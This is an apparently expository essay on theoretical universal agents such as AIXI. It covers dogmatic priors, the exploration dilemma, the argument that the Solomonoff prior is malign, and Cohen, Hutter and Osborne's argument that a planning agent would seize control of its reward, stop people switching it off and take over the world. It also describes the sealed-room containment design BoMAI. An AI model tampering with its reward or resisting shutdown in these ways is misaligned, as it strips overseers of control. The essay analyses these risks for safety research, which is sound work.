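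A difference of a few bits in model length can change whether the robot chooses its usual shelf or an untried side corridor. The robot has one shift left, and the usual shelf gives a reward of 10. Model A and the longer model C predict a reward of 12 a shift in the corridor, while model B predicts 0. In the table, only the length of model A varies, with B fixed at 102 bits and C at 107.

| Length of A (bits) | Weights of A, B and C | Expected reward in the corridor | Selecting agent | Averaging agent | Sampling agent's chance of going |
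|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.886, 0.111, 0.003 | 10.7 | goes | goes | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.795, 0.199, 0.006 | 9.6 | goes | stays | 0.80 |
| 103 | 0.327, 0.653, 0.020 | 4.2 | stays | stays | 0.35 |

If another language makes A three bits longer, B has the most weight, about 0.65, and both the selecting and the averaging agent decline to take the corridor. If another language makes A one bit shorter, both agents take it. The corridor, the robot's history and the three models' predictions are the same in every row.

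With more shifts left and a door that stays open, the averaging agent can still correct for an unlucky choice of language, but it needs more remaining shifts to justify a visit to the corridor. Two are enough in the original language, while ten are needed when A is three bits longer. If the door locks behind the robot, it can't use what it learns inside, so it can't correct for the language.

### A universal prior that holds AIXI to any policy

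Leike and Hutter show that this problem has no upper limit for AIXI. Their construction is an earlier version of the one in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, in which a twin of the agent's mixture predicts zero reward for ever after any departure from a fixed policy. If $\xi$ is an ordinary universal mixture, $\pi$ any computable policy, however poor, and $\nu$ the twin that punishes departures from $\pi$, the new mixture is

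$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

for some small positive $\varepsilon$. It is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight. Leike and Hutter call it a dogmatic prior. The later version also covers classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture.

As in the later version, the agent keeps following $\pi$ whenever the original mixture gives that policy a value above $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent keeps following a policy that it expects to earn 0.02 a step, even if a different action would earn 1 a step.

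The theorem's conditions are mild. The policy $\pi$ must be computable, the rewards bounded, and the sets of actions and observations finite. The agent must have followed $\pi$ so far, and the reward it expects from continuing to do so must stay above $\varepsilon$. If the expected reward falls below $\varepsilon$, the agent may deviate from $\pi$, since it would risk little reward by doing so.

Translating programs between the old machine and the new one also takes few bits. Leike and Hutter calculate that the new machine can run every program of the old one with $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. To run the new machine's programs, the old machine needs roughly enough extra bits to describe itself, the policy and $\varepsilon$, and this description is short for a policy like "do nothing". Requiring short translators between the two machines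 would therefore not exclude this prior.

In one published example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and a policy gets every third bit right and the others wrong. With the dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half. This AIXI may have excellent beliefs about the sequence, but it gives the wrong answers because it expects to lose all future reward if it gives the right ones.

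There are exceptions. If the agent maximises only the next reward, a prediction that all later rewards will be zero doesn't affect its choice, and AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences. Averaging agents also learn to act optimally in ergodic worlds, where no action permanently rules out any situation, provided that they plan further ahead over time.

A second construction in the same paper makes AIXI indifferent instead of stubborn. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and lives for $m$ steps. The construction uses a universal machine on which every program begins with $m$ extra bits, and the machine reverses the agent's $k$-th action whenever the $k$-th extra bit is 1. All strings of extra bits have equal weight, so under this prior the agent's actions make no difference to what it expects to receive, and every policy is optimal. This construction is easier to dismiss because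 it lengthens every program by $m$ bits and the machine has to be built for a particular lifespan.

### What is left of AIXI's claims to optimality

Researchers have defended AIXI as the best possible agent in several senses, and the bad priors weaken most of them. One is that AIXI has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. The measure adds up a policy's value in every computable environment, weighted by the universal prior:

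$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's value in environment $\nu$. AIXI maximises this sum if it uses the same prior as the sum. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on the measure with the original prior. Conversely, an ordinary AIXI scores near zero if the measure gives nearly all its weight to a world where AIXI's own first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum under some universal prior.

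Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Any two different policies choose different actions at some point. Some computable environment leads up to that point, then gives reward forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and no reward otherwise. Another environment does the reverse, so neither policy dominates the other.

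Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural, and one could fairly object that nobody would choose them, but it is hard to say what a natural machine is. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable distribution over machines that he looked for does not exist. Designers could require a machine with a short translator to some reference machine, but then they would have to choose the reference machine. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* lists whether complexity is simply subjective as an unsolved question.

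The theorems show that some universal priors are terrible, but not that a typical one is. They do show that preferring simple models and considering all computable ones guarantees nothing about how an agent will treat an action it has not tried.

### The exploration dilemma

Choosing a sensible language does not ensure that AIXI will learn to act optimally. Orseau proved in 2010 that, because of the "good enough effect", AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, meaning that the gap between its value and the best available value need not vanish over time. The proof requires only that the agent gives the true world some positive weight, so a better language does not remove the effect, and for each universal prior there is some environment in which the gap persists.

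Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting. The agent values future rewards less, so it has to start collecting rewards early, when it knows little and relies heavily on its prior. Once it stops exploring, it keeps whatever bias the prior gave it.

The obvious remedy is more exploration. BayesExp, which adds bursts of information seeking to an averaging agent, is weakly asymptotically optimal. This means that the gap between its performance and the best possible performance, averaged over time, goes to zero whichever universal machine defines the prior. Leike and Hutter point out that this guarantee requires BayesExp to take actions that it already believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

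Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove this formally in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They first show that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every sequence of actions infinitely often. Roughly, if the agent gave up some sequence for good, there would be a second world, identical to the first except that after a certain date the sequence leads to very high rewards for ever. Because the agent never tries the sequence again, it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both worlds, and so misses the rewards in the second. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in every computable world, so it can't give up any sequence for good.

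From this they conclude that every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent is therefore eventually destroyed or loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, although they concede in a footnote that the word does not really suit an agent that only plays chess. The theorem assumes that the agent does not receive near-maximal rewards for ever, because such an agent could safely stop exploring. The result holds without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents that existed when they wrote.

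A stronger form of optimality requires the gap itself to go to zero. Leike and Hutter list this as impossible, but the proof covers only deterministic agents, as Catt (2022) explains in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents a randomised agent, Inq, that achieves this stronger optimality in all computable environments if it looks only a bounded distance ahead. The more Inq expects to learn from a period of exploration, the more likely it is to begin one. Whether any agent can do the same with an unbounded horizon is an open question.

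An agent that explores as little as AIXI may never escape a bad prior, while one that explores enough to escape any prior will eventually try a fatal action. The theorems put no limit on how long that takes, so the agent could be useful for a long time before then. The dilemma also depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable world, and designers who give up that guarantee can build a safer agent. Catt reports that Mentee, an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor, did better in a small maze with traps than asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell into them.

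### What happened in the mazes

Aslanides and colleagues implemented agents that show some of these effects in mazes. An agent starts in the top left corner and senses only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. It cannot see the reward dispenser and has to recognise it by the rewards it receives. The planner simulates 600 possible futures before each action. Each result is an average over 50 runs. The agents include the averaging, selecting and sampling agents and three knowledge-seeking ones.

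The dispenser in the standard maze gives a reward three times in four. There, the version of the selecting agent that keeps a model until something strictly contradicts it failed because it preferred nearby tiles. *AIXIjs*, the thesis behind the experiments, reports that the agent assumed the dispenser was on its starting tile and stayed there for the whole run. If the tile really had the dispenser, the chance of getting nothing for $t$ steps would be $0.25^t$. This falls below 0.1 per cent after five steps and to about $10^{-120}$ after 200, but it never reaches zero, so the lack of reward never strictly contradicts the model.

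The rule for giving up a model is more at fault than the preference for simple models. Under the two-part sum, each step without a reward would add 2 bits to the corner model's total, so even a 10-bit lead would be gone after five steps.

The planner, as well as the order of the tiles, may help explain why the selecting agent won in the maze where the dispenser always gives a reward. Aslanides and colleagues found that the averaging agent did worse in this maze than in the noisy one, a result they call paradoxical. They suggest that the averaging agent ruled out hypotheses so fast that its short-sighted planner seldom found any reward to plan for.

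*AIXIjs* also tests the dogmatic prior. The averaging agent began with a high probability, but less than 1, that the tiles next to it were traps that would take away 5 points a step for ever. It lost only 1 point a step by waiting in the corner. The maze had no traps, but the agent never learned this because it stayed in its corner throughout. A far-sighted agent that expected about 75 points a step from the dispenser would need to be roughly 95 per cent sure of the traps to behave like this. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead may need less certainty.

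The thesis plots the agents' rewards as curves, but gives numbers for how much of the maze the knowledge-seeking agents explored. One of these agents seeks information gain, a reduction in its uncertainty about which model is true. The other two, named Square and Shannon after the formulas they use, seek observations they consider improbable. Each agent ran with two classes of models. In one, the candidate worlds differ only in the position of a single dispenser. In the other, the agent has separate beliefs about each tile. The table gives the percentage of reachable tiles visited after 200 steps, with one standard deviation.

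| Agent | One dispenser, unknown position | Separate beliefs about each tile |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.93 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

As with the averaging agent, changing what each agent considered possible changed how much it explored, although its goal stayed the same. After finding the only dispenser, the information-gain agent wandered at random, while the other two stayed there because the dispenser's irregular rewards were the only thing left that they couldn't predict.

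That habit earned Square and Shannon more reward than the averaging agent, which, unlike them, was trying to earn reward. Aslanides had expected the averaging agent to set the upper limit. He considers two explanations, an error in the planning code and a peculiarity of the planner, but finds neither likely and leaves the result unexplained. The two accounts of the experiments also differ on how the averaging agent did with separate beliefs about each tile. It earned considerably less according to the thesis, but significantly more according to the 2017 paper. The runs where an agent never leaves its corner are easy to trust because they have a clear mechanism, but the rankings by reward deserve more caution.

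### The argument that the universal prior is malign

In the dogmatic prior, someone adds the misleading environment on purpose. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that an ordinary universal prior may already give a lot of weight to misleading programs. Mark Xu set out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The Solomonoff prior is the universal prior as it was originally used, to predict sequences.

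Suppose people record a long sequence of bits from a camera, predict the next bits with a universal prior, and use the predictions to make important decisions. Some programs in the prior simulate an entire universe and then read off bits from one place in it. Some of these universes may contain intelligent beings. If such beings worked out that people elsewhere rely on a universal prior, they could reproduce the camera's record at a conspicuous place in their own universe. A short program that reads that place would then predict the camera well and gain weight. At a decisive moment, the beings could change the bits there to influence the decision.

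The easiest part to accept is that such programs exist. The prior counts only the length of a program, so it penalises a simulation that runs for billions of years no more than one of the same length that stops at once. If the laws of a universe are simple, the program that simulates it can be short. The honest explanation of the camera's record relies on the same assumption, since it too probably consists of some physical laws and a way to find the camera.

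The argument also requires some civilisations to care about the decisions of people in another universe, though most may not. If one in a thousand does, the programs that lead to such civilisations lose a factor of a thousand in weight, or about ten bits.

Much depends on which explanation is shorter. The honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and the location of the camera. The rival program has to specify the laws of the other universe and the place where its inhabitants write their output. They can't imitate every camera at once, so it also pays $s$ bits if they devote a share of $2^{-s}$ of their effort to this one:

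$$L_{\text{laws}} + L_{\text{camera}} \quad \text{against} \quad L'_{\text{laws}} + L_{\text{output}} + s$$

Suppose both sets of laws take 400 bits, the camera's location 250, the output's location 50, and $s$ is 140. The honest program then takes 650 bits and the rival 590, so the rival starts with $2^{60}$ times the weight. If $s$ is 250 instead, the rival takes 700 bits and the honest program is 50 bits shorter. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Supporters of the argument expect the rival to have more weight because the agents behind it can choose a place that is easy to specify and can concentrate on records that matter to someone's decisions, while the honest program has to specify one unremarkable camera in a vast universe.

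The beings must also predict very accurately for a long time. If they gave each observation a probability only 0.1 per cent lower than the honest program does, a lead of 60 bits would last about 42,000 observations, or less than twelve hours for a camera that takes one picture a second. To do better, they would need to know our physics in detail and simulate our history almost perfectly. This is conceivable with unlimited computation, but it means the argument requires much more than the existence of intelligent life somewhere in the prior.

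Suppose the beings manage it. The damage to a predictor is limited, because the program loses weight as soon as the true observation contradicts its prediction, and the total number of mistakes is bounded. However, the bound doesn't limit how serious each mistake is, so it still allows one at the worst possible moment. An agent is in a worse position, because a program that predicts disaster after some action may keep the agent from ever taking it, and then no observation can refute the prediction. The beings could steer an agent this way without losing any weight, just as a dogmatic prior does.

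Behaviour also depends on how the agent uses its weights. An agent that selects the highest-weighted program plans entirely with the rival program even if it leads by only one bit. If the agent instead averages over programs and rewards are bounded, the influence of such rivals is limited to their combined weight.

### Objections and replies

One reply is that the people with the camera could remove the rival's advantage. They know they are using the predictions for a decision, so they could build this fact into the prior and make cameras like theirs take fewer bits to specify. But someone would have to write that condition formally, and the ordinary universal prior contains nothing like it. Cole Wyeth makes a related point in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction has no bias towards worlds in which a computer is carrying out the prediction,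 although anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of that universe. Wyeth thinks this omission gives the malign prior argument some credence, but he has many reservations about whether it works.

Another objection is that the beings cannot work out exactly what the people with the camera will predict, because they live inside a program and no program can compute the universal prior. They would need an approximation of the prior, which may contain beings who use a cruder approximation, and so on. It is unclear whether this series converges. A defender can answer that the beings need only a rough idea of which records matter and which outputs are easy to find, much as people can reason about the prior without computing it. It is not known how rough this idea can be before the programs lose their advantage.

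A reader who replied to Wyeth under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* expects the argument to fail at one of these points once someone tries to formalise it. Both that expectation and the argument itself are guesses so far, since neither has been proved. *Malign Prior Arguments*, abramdemski's index of the debate, lists contributions from 2018 to 2025 that disagree even on what the argument is about. David Matolcsi regards it as "a special case of a simpler argument", while Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but denies that this is a big deal. Some critics hold that the oddities of the universal prior are irrelevant, because any reasoner that takes seriously the possibility of living in a simulation would face a similar problem.

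The same reader also raises a more practical doubt. Solomonoff induction cannot run in our universe, so the reader questions whether the argument applies to approximations that can. A learner with limited computing resources cannot simulate a universe for billions of years, and a prior that penalises memory as well as length would count against programs that try. But a program may not need to simulate a whole universe to contain something that predicts well in pursuit of its own goals. In another essay on abramdemski's list, the forum author evhub asks whether even the smallest circuit that performs a given task could be deceptive.

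## The argument that a planning agent will pursue its reward signal

An agent can also make a harmful plan because its world model is right. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. When people send a high reward to show that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute this conclusion, and that it gives the agent an incentive to take control of its own reward.

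### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, the paper's first author, explained the argument in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He first sets aside the problem that nobody can measure how good the world is. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect this number, because nobody can write a model of the real world for it.

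Cohen compares two world models that the agent might learn. On the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, and on the proximal model, it equals the number in the camera's image. The names refer to distance from the agent's computation. Other proximal models equate the reward with something even closer to that computation, such as the number that travels down a wire after the program has read the image.

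As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models fit the data equally well, so their relative weights stay the same as in the prior. A better box would not help, since this one is already perfect. The ambiguity arises because the number has to reach the agent by some physical route, and it would also arise with economic data sent over the internet.

One of the hosts asked why the designers don't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that he had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence into a program that chooses actions according to the sentence's meaning, although he did not call it impossible. Language models now follow written instructions, but they learn to do so from examples and rewards, which also reach them through a physical process.

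### Why the agent might run a test

If someone holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera, the distal model predicts that the reward will still equal the number on the box, while the proximal model predicts a reward of 1. An agent can find out which model is correct by holding up the sheet.

Some invented numbers show when this is worthwhile. Suppose the agent's ordinary work keeps the box at 0.6 a day. On the day of the test it gets less work done, and the box drops to 0.5. If the distal model is true, the test costs the agent 0.1. If the proximal model is true, the agent gets 1 instead of 0.6 on that day and every later one. With $n$ days left and a posterior weight of $p$ on the proximal model, an averaging agent expects the test to gain it

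$$0.4\,n\,p - 0.1\,(1-p)$$

This is positive whenever the proximal model has more than $1/(4n)$ times the weight of the distal model. With 1,000 days left, the agent runs the test unless the proximal model is at least 12 bits longer than the distal one. With a million days left, the threshold is 22 bits.

A long planning horizon can therefore make the test worthwhile even if the agent considers the proximal model very unlikely. But the difference in length needed to make the test not worthwhile grows slowly, by about 3.3 bits for each tenfold increase in the horizon. If the proximal model were 41 bits longer, the agent would not run this test even with a planning horizon of a billion years.

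The argument fits an averaging agent best. A selecting agent that chooses the distal model never runs a test. If the proximal model is shorter, a selecting agent chooses that model and holds up the sheet without needing a test. A sampling agent will probably draw the proximal model eventually and hold up the sheet.

### What the agent does after the test

The agent's computer treats whatever number the program reads as the reward, so the sheet of paper gives the agent a reward of 1. The distal model predicted 0.5, so it loses nearly all its weight.

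When someone moved the lamp, the parcel-carrying robot corrected its error after the expected rewards didn't arrive, because its reward really did depend on the shelf. The agent also learns something true from the test with the sheet of paper, but what it learns leads it away from what its designers wanted. This is still goal misgeneralisation, but a simplicity prior doesn't cause it here. A strong enough prior in favour of the distal model would have prevented it.

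The agent now plans to maximise the number the camera records. It could leave the sheet in place, but people would notice and switch it off. A plan that stops them from interfering earns more reward. Cohen told Hear This Idea that the best plan, if possible, is to take over the world and devote all available resources to protecting the camera.

The agent has reason to keep securing its reward even when it is almost certain to get it. In Cohen's example, the agent can raise its probability of getting the maximum reward for the next million years from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$. If failure would mean no reward, the improvement is worth about 0.9 years of maximum reward. People would weigh this gain against the resources it uses up, but the agent's objective includes no such tradeoff.

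The host suggested that an agent might find it easier to change a number in its own memory than to take over the world. Cohen answered that the agent would still expect someone to shut it down the next day. An agent whose model ties reward to a memory cell therefore has the same reason to seek control.

### The six assumptions

Cohen lists the paper's assumptions in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay for a prize competition. He also estimates how likely each assumption is to fail for various shares of very advanced agents, if at least ten groups run such agents without trying to avoid the problem. He deliberately gives optimistic estimates, so the probabilities of failure he actually believes may be lower.

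| Assumption | Cohen's chance that it fails, and for what share of agents |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does | 10% for at least 5% of agents |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | 40% for at least 40%, 10% for at least 80%, 5% for at least 90% |
| 3. It has no large bias against the proximal model in favour of the distal one | 25% for at least 35%, 10% for at least 75%, 3% for at least 90% |
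| 4. A test between the two models costs little according to both | 30% for at least 30%, 10% for at least 70%, 3% for at least 90% |
| 5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | 15% for at least 10% |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game that it is possible to win | 5% for at least 1% |

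Cohen gives a 10 per cent chance that every such agent breaks at least one of the assumptions. All these figures are his own judgement, and he did not measure how often agents meet the conditions.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to the proximal model, and the last two make the outcome catastrophic. If only the first four were true, an agent might still hold sheets of paper in front of cameras, but people could stop it and change the design.

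Cohen defends the first assumption with the example of a therapist. To do better than a human therapist, an agent would have to form hypotheses about the causes of a patient's depression at least as well as the therapist does. The second assumption has known exceptions, including a pessimistic agent that Cohen designed and a quantiliser, which looks for a high-scoring action among those a human might plausibly take. Cohen treats rational planning as the likely result of ordinary progress in reinforcement learning.

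Whether the fourth assumption holds depends on how far ahead the agent plans. In the example above, an agent with five days left runs the test only if the proximal model has more than a twentieth of the distal model's weight. Cohen accepts that a short horizon casts serious doubt on this assumption, but expects many developers to want agents that plan for the long term.

Cohen also admits that the argument only works if the agent can test the two models. An agent that knows it has stopped receiving rewards can't do this, and if it is rational it would maximise the average of the models' predictions. In the box example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and protect it, and would also try hard to raise the number on the box. The people around it might then get much of what they wanted. But this depends on averaging, since an agent that selects one model would pursue only one of the two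 goals.

Tom Everitt, a researcher on agent incentives, has proposed an agent based on a related idea. It works out what rewards it would have seen under a fixed policy that its designers know to be safe, and learns about its goal only from those rewards. The safe policy presumably never covers the camera, so the agent never gets evidence that distinguishes the models, whatever it does itself.

### How simple is the proximal model?

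The third assumption matters most, because it determines whether a simplicity prior prevents the failure. It can hold even if the proximal model is the longer one, provided the difference is not so large that the agent ignores that model. The earlier calculation suggests that a few dozen bits could be enough for the agent to ignore it.

Cohen concedes that the assumption probably fails for an agent that plays only chess. The distal model, in which the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward, is short. The rival model is longer because it has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the winner. The agent would treat the distal model as certain, and it is hard to see how it could test one model against the other using only chess moves.

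He expects agents that do economically useful work to be different, because they have to model the real world anyway. Once an agent's world model includes computers and cameras in detail, tying the reward to what a camera records adds little complexity. Developers may also give many agents a world model pretrained on other data, which would already contain these details.

Some useful problems do fit into a small artificial world, and one of Cohen's examples is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But people had to work out that predicting these shapes would be valuable, and he argues that a very advanced agent could find such problems better than they can. Its operators would then have little reason to confine it to a small world.

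He also argues that an agent which dismisses the proximal model without evidence is dogmatic, and that it would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses and become less competent. This is a weaker argument, because a prior can be biased on one question and sensible on most others. A bias against the proximal model doesn't make the agent less competent at ordinary work, where both models make the same predictions.

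If a world model already describes both the box and the camera, the remaining difference is how many bits it takes to point to each. That difference could favour either model. In a shop, for example, "the customer is satisfied" may take more bits to specify than "the rating in this database field". In another setting, the agent may already need the intended quantity for many other predictions, so pointing to it would take fewer bits. Cohen does not measure this difference for a real agent in either his interview or his essay. A neural network has no obvious program with bits to count, so both sides rely mostly on intuition.

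Designers might be able to lengthen the proximal model. One of the podcast's hosts suggested holding up false numbers during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count, for instance by pressing a button. The distal model stays the same, but the proximal model needs an extra clause for when someone presses the button. Cohen thought it worth investigating whether many such additions could make the agent ignore the proximal model. If each clause took ten bits, five would be enough in the earlier example, even over a billion years. But a single general clause, such as "unless the operators cancel the reward", might cover all the cases, and further examples would not make the model any longer.

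### The delusion box and diagrams of reward tampering

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a similar problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave agents modelled on AIXI a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. They compared a reward-maximising agent with three others, which seek a set goal, accurate predictions and knowledge respectively. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as intended. The device is useless to that agent because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself. The reward-maximising agent can use the device to give itself the maximum reward, and then only has to survive.

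The delusion box gives the agent an easy way to tamper, but an agent also needs a world model in which tampering looks worthwhile. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) explain in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* how AIXI would probably acquire one. In one of AIXI's models, the reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If the designers deliver the reward this way, that model is true and will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. AIXI would then take over the world to control the key, if some policy could achieve this.

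Cohen said on Hear This Idea that earlier arguments about AI risk left out the fact that both the distal and the proximal model are viable. His newer argument uses a weaker premise about the agent's initial beliefs, which is that the agent considers the proximal model worth testing, even if it starts out strongly favouring the distal one.

Everitt and others use causal influence diagrams to analyse the same incentives. These diagrams have nodes for the agent's action, the things it can affect and its reward, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent may have a reason to influence something if a path of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its reward. In the box example, one path runs from the action through the state of the world, the box and the camera image to the reward. Another runs from the action directly to the camera image and then to the reward. The designers want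 the agent to earn reward through the first path, but it can tamper with the camera image through the second.

The diagrams separate two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the function that computes its reward, for example by rewriting the program that reads the digits so that it always returns 1. It can also change the input to that function by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera.

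*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, proposes current-RF (reward function) optimisation as a remedy for the first kind. The agent uses its current reward function to score every plan, including plans that would replace that function. It then gains nothing by replacing the function, because the current one still scores the plan.

This remedy doesn't prevent the second kind of tampering, because the old program would give full marks to a predicted image of a sheet of paper with a 1 on it. Everitt and others propose a separate remedy for that kind, but Cohen objects that it works only if the agent knows its environment in advance, which would require designers to write a perfect model of the world by hand. Cohen also thinks the first kind is hardly a problem for model-based agents, because an agent that already knows its reward function doesn't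 need to learn a model of it, and so never comes to predict that its actions could change that function.

### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents do not optimise reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses rewards to adjust a network's parameters, strengthening the computations that led to reward. The trained network acts on the resulting tendencies and need not represent reward. A robot rewarded for parcels on a shelf may simply become disposed to put parcels on shelves.

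Cohen answered critics who hold this view by describing an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first attempts at each game to find out what earns reward, and then act on what it has learned. His critics replied that people manage this with prior ideas about what counts as success in a game. Cohen responded that if reward measures success, looking for success and looking for reward are the same behaviour. An agent that has learned to look for reward in new games should also try it elsewhere, and find that it works there.

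This supports the first assumption better than the third. To play a new game well, an agent has to test whether coins or doors earn points, but both hypotheses are distal in Cohen's terms. It could master many games without considering the memory cell that stores the score. Cohen accepts that an agent could play superhuman chess while trying only to win. He says his critics show that an agent will probably consider the distal model, then wrongly conclude that it will consider no other. That complaint is fair, but he still has to explain why the agent would consider the proximal model, which brings the dispute back to how simple that model is.

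The critics also point out that people do not generally try to maximise the dopamine in their brains. Cohen replies that this would be evidence about reinforcement learners only if people learned all their goals through reinforcement, which he thinks is plainly false. People feel sexual attraction, for example, before any experience could have rewarded it. But the critics' account includes a reward system that genes hard-code into the brain, which may explain part of what Cohen attributes to instinct. Evidence about people does not settle what an artificial planner would do.

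Turner's objection applies best to agents that learn a policy directly. A planner that adds up predicted rewards and chooses the plan with the highest total does optimise the reward its model predicts, because its designers built it to do so.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, raises a different objection, which does apply to some planners. In his account, the agent judges plans with a learned value function, which estimates from past experience how good a situation or plan is, and the reward only corrects this function after the agent has acted.

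Suppose that in the box example the agent's value function assigns ordinary work a value of 0.6. It assigns the plan with the sheet of paper 0.1, because days with a blocked camera have gone badly. The world model may correctly predict that the sheet would bring a reward of 1, but this prediction doesn't affect the agent's choice. If a sheet with a 1 on it then falls in front of the camera by accident, the agent gets a reward of 1. If each such experience moves the plan's value halfway towards the reward, the first accident raises it to 0.55 and a second raises it to 0.775, at which point the agent prefers the sheet to its work.

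In this example the value function protects the agent only until the agent has had enough of the wrong experience. An agent that can foresee how the experience would change it may avoid the experience, much as a person may refuse to try an addictive drug. How far Byrnes's account answers Cohen therefore depends on the agent's design. The planner PlaNet adds up predicted rewards, so Cohen's argument applies to it if its reward model gives enough weight to the proximal hypothesis. The argument applies partly to planners that add up predicted rewards over a few steps and use a value function for everything later.

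### A boxed agent with a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) had already described an agent that avoids the problem in theory, called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator enters text and a reward between 0 and 1. They interact in episodes with a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

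The agent is myopic, meaning it tries to maximise only the reward of the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who leaves after all the rewards for that episode are fixed. Taking over the world therefore could not increase those rewards.

The room has to keep information in. The proposed design puts the operator in a glass box surrounded by two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between the layers, and adds a cage that blocks radio waves. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could easily afford this.

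#### How it chooses a model and when it asks for help

BoMAI is a selecting agent that chooses its world model afresh, by posterior weight, at the start of each episode. It leaves exploration to a human mentor, who is not the operator and who sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode. The probability of this is

$$p_{\text{exp}} = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \text{IG}\}$$

where IG is the information about the world and the mentor's policy that the agent expects to gain from such an episode, and $\eta$ is a constant that sets how readily it asks for help.

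Four theorems concern BoMAI's ability. They assume that the true world is among its models, that the mentor's true policy is among the policies it considers, and that its prior has finite entropy, which means that it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. The first theorem limits the mentor's involvement:

$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{i} p_{\text{exp}}(i)^2 \le \frac{\eta\, \text{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\, w(\mu)}$$

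Here $p_{\text{exp}}(i)$ is the probability that the mentor takes over in episode $i$, $\text{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior, and the denominator is the product of the prior weights of the mentor's policy $\pi^h$ and the true world $\mu$. Because the sum is finite, $p_{\text{exp}}(i)$ shrinks to zero. By the next two theorems, the chosen model's predictions become accurate for both the mentor's policy and the agent's own plans. BoMAI therefore eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

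#### Why its prior penalises memory

An agent can make accurate predictions about these policies and still be unsafe. The computer has to store the reward in a memory cell, so the agent could model the reward either as what the operator enters or as whatever the cell contains. Both models can be equally accurate if nobody has ever tampered with the cell. But an agent that plans with the second model might trick the operator into starting some outside process that later changes the cell.

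A causal diagram of the real set-up contains no useful path through the outside world, because each episode ends before the door opens. But the agent plans with its learned model, which may contain such a path. Cohen and colleagues therefore warn that good properties in a diagram of the real set-up do not guarantee good behaviour.

The proposed solution is an unusual simplicity prior. Each world model is a Turing machine, a simple formal computer that stores data in cells on a tape. The machine can use unlimited memory between episodes but only $\ell$ cells during an episode. The model's prior weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1/1024$, each extra cell lowers the weight as much as ten extra bits of program length.

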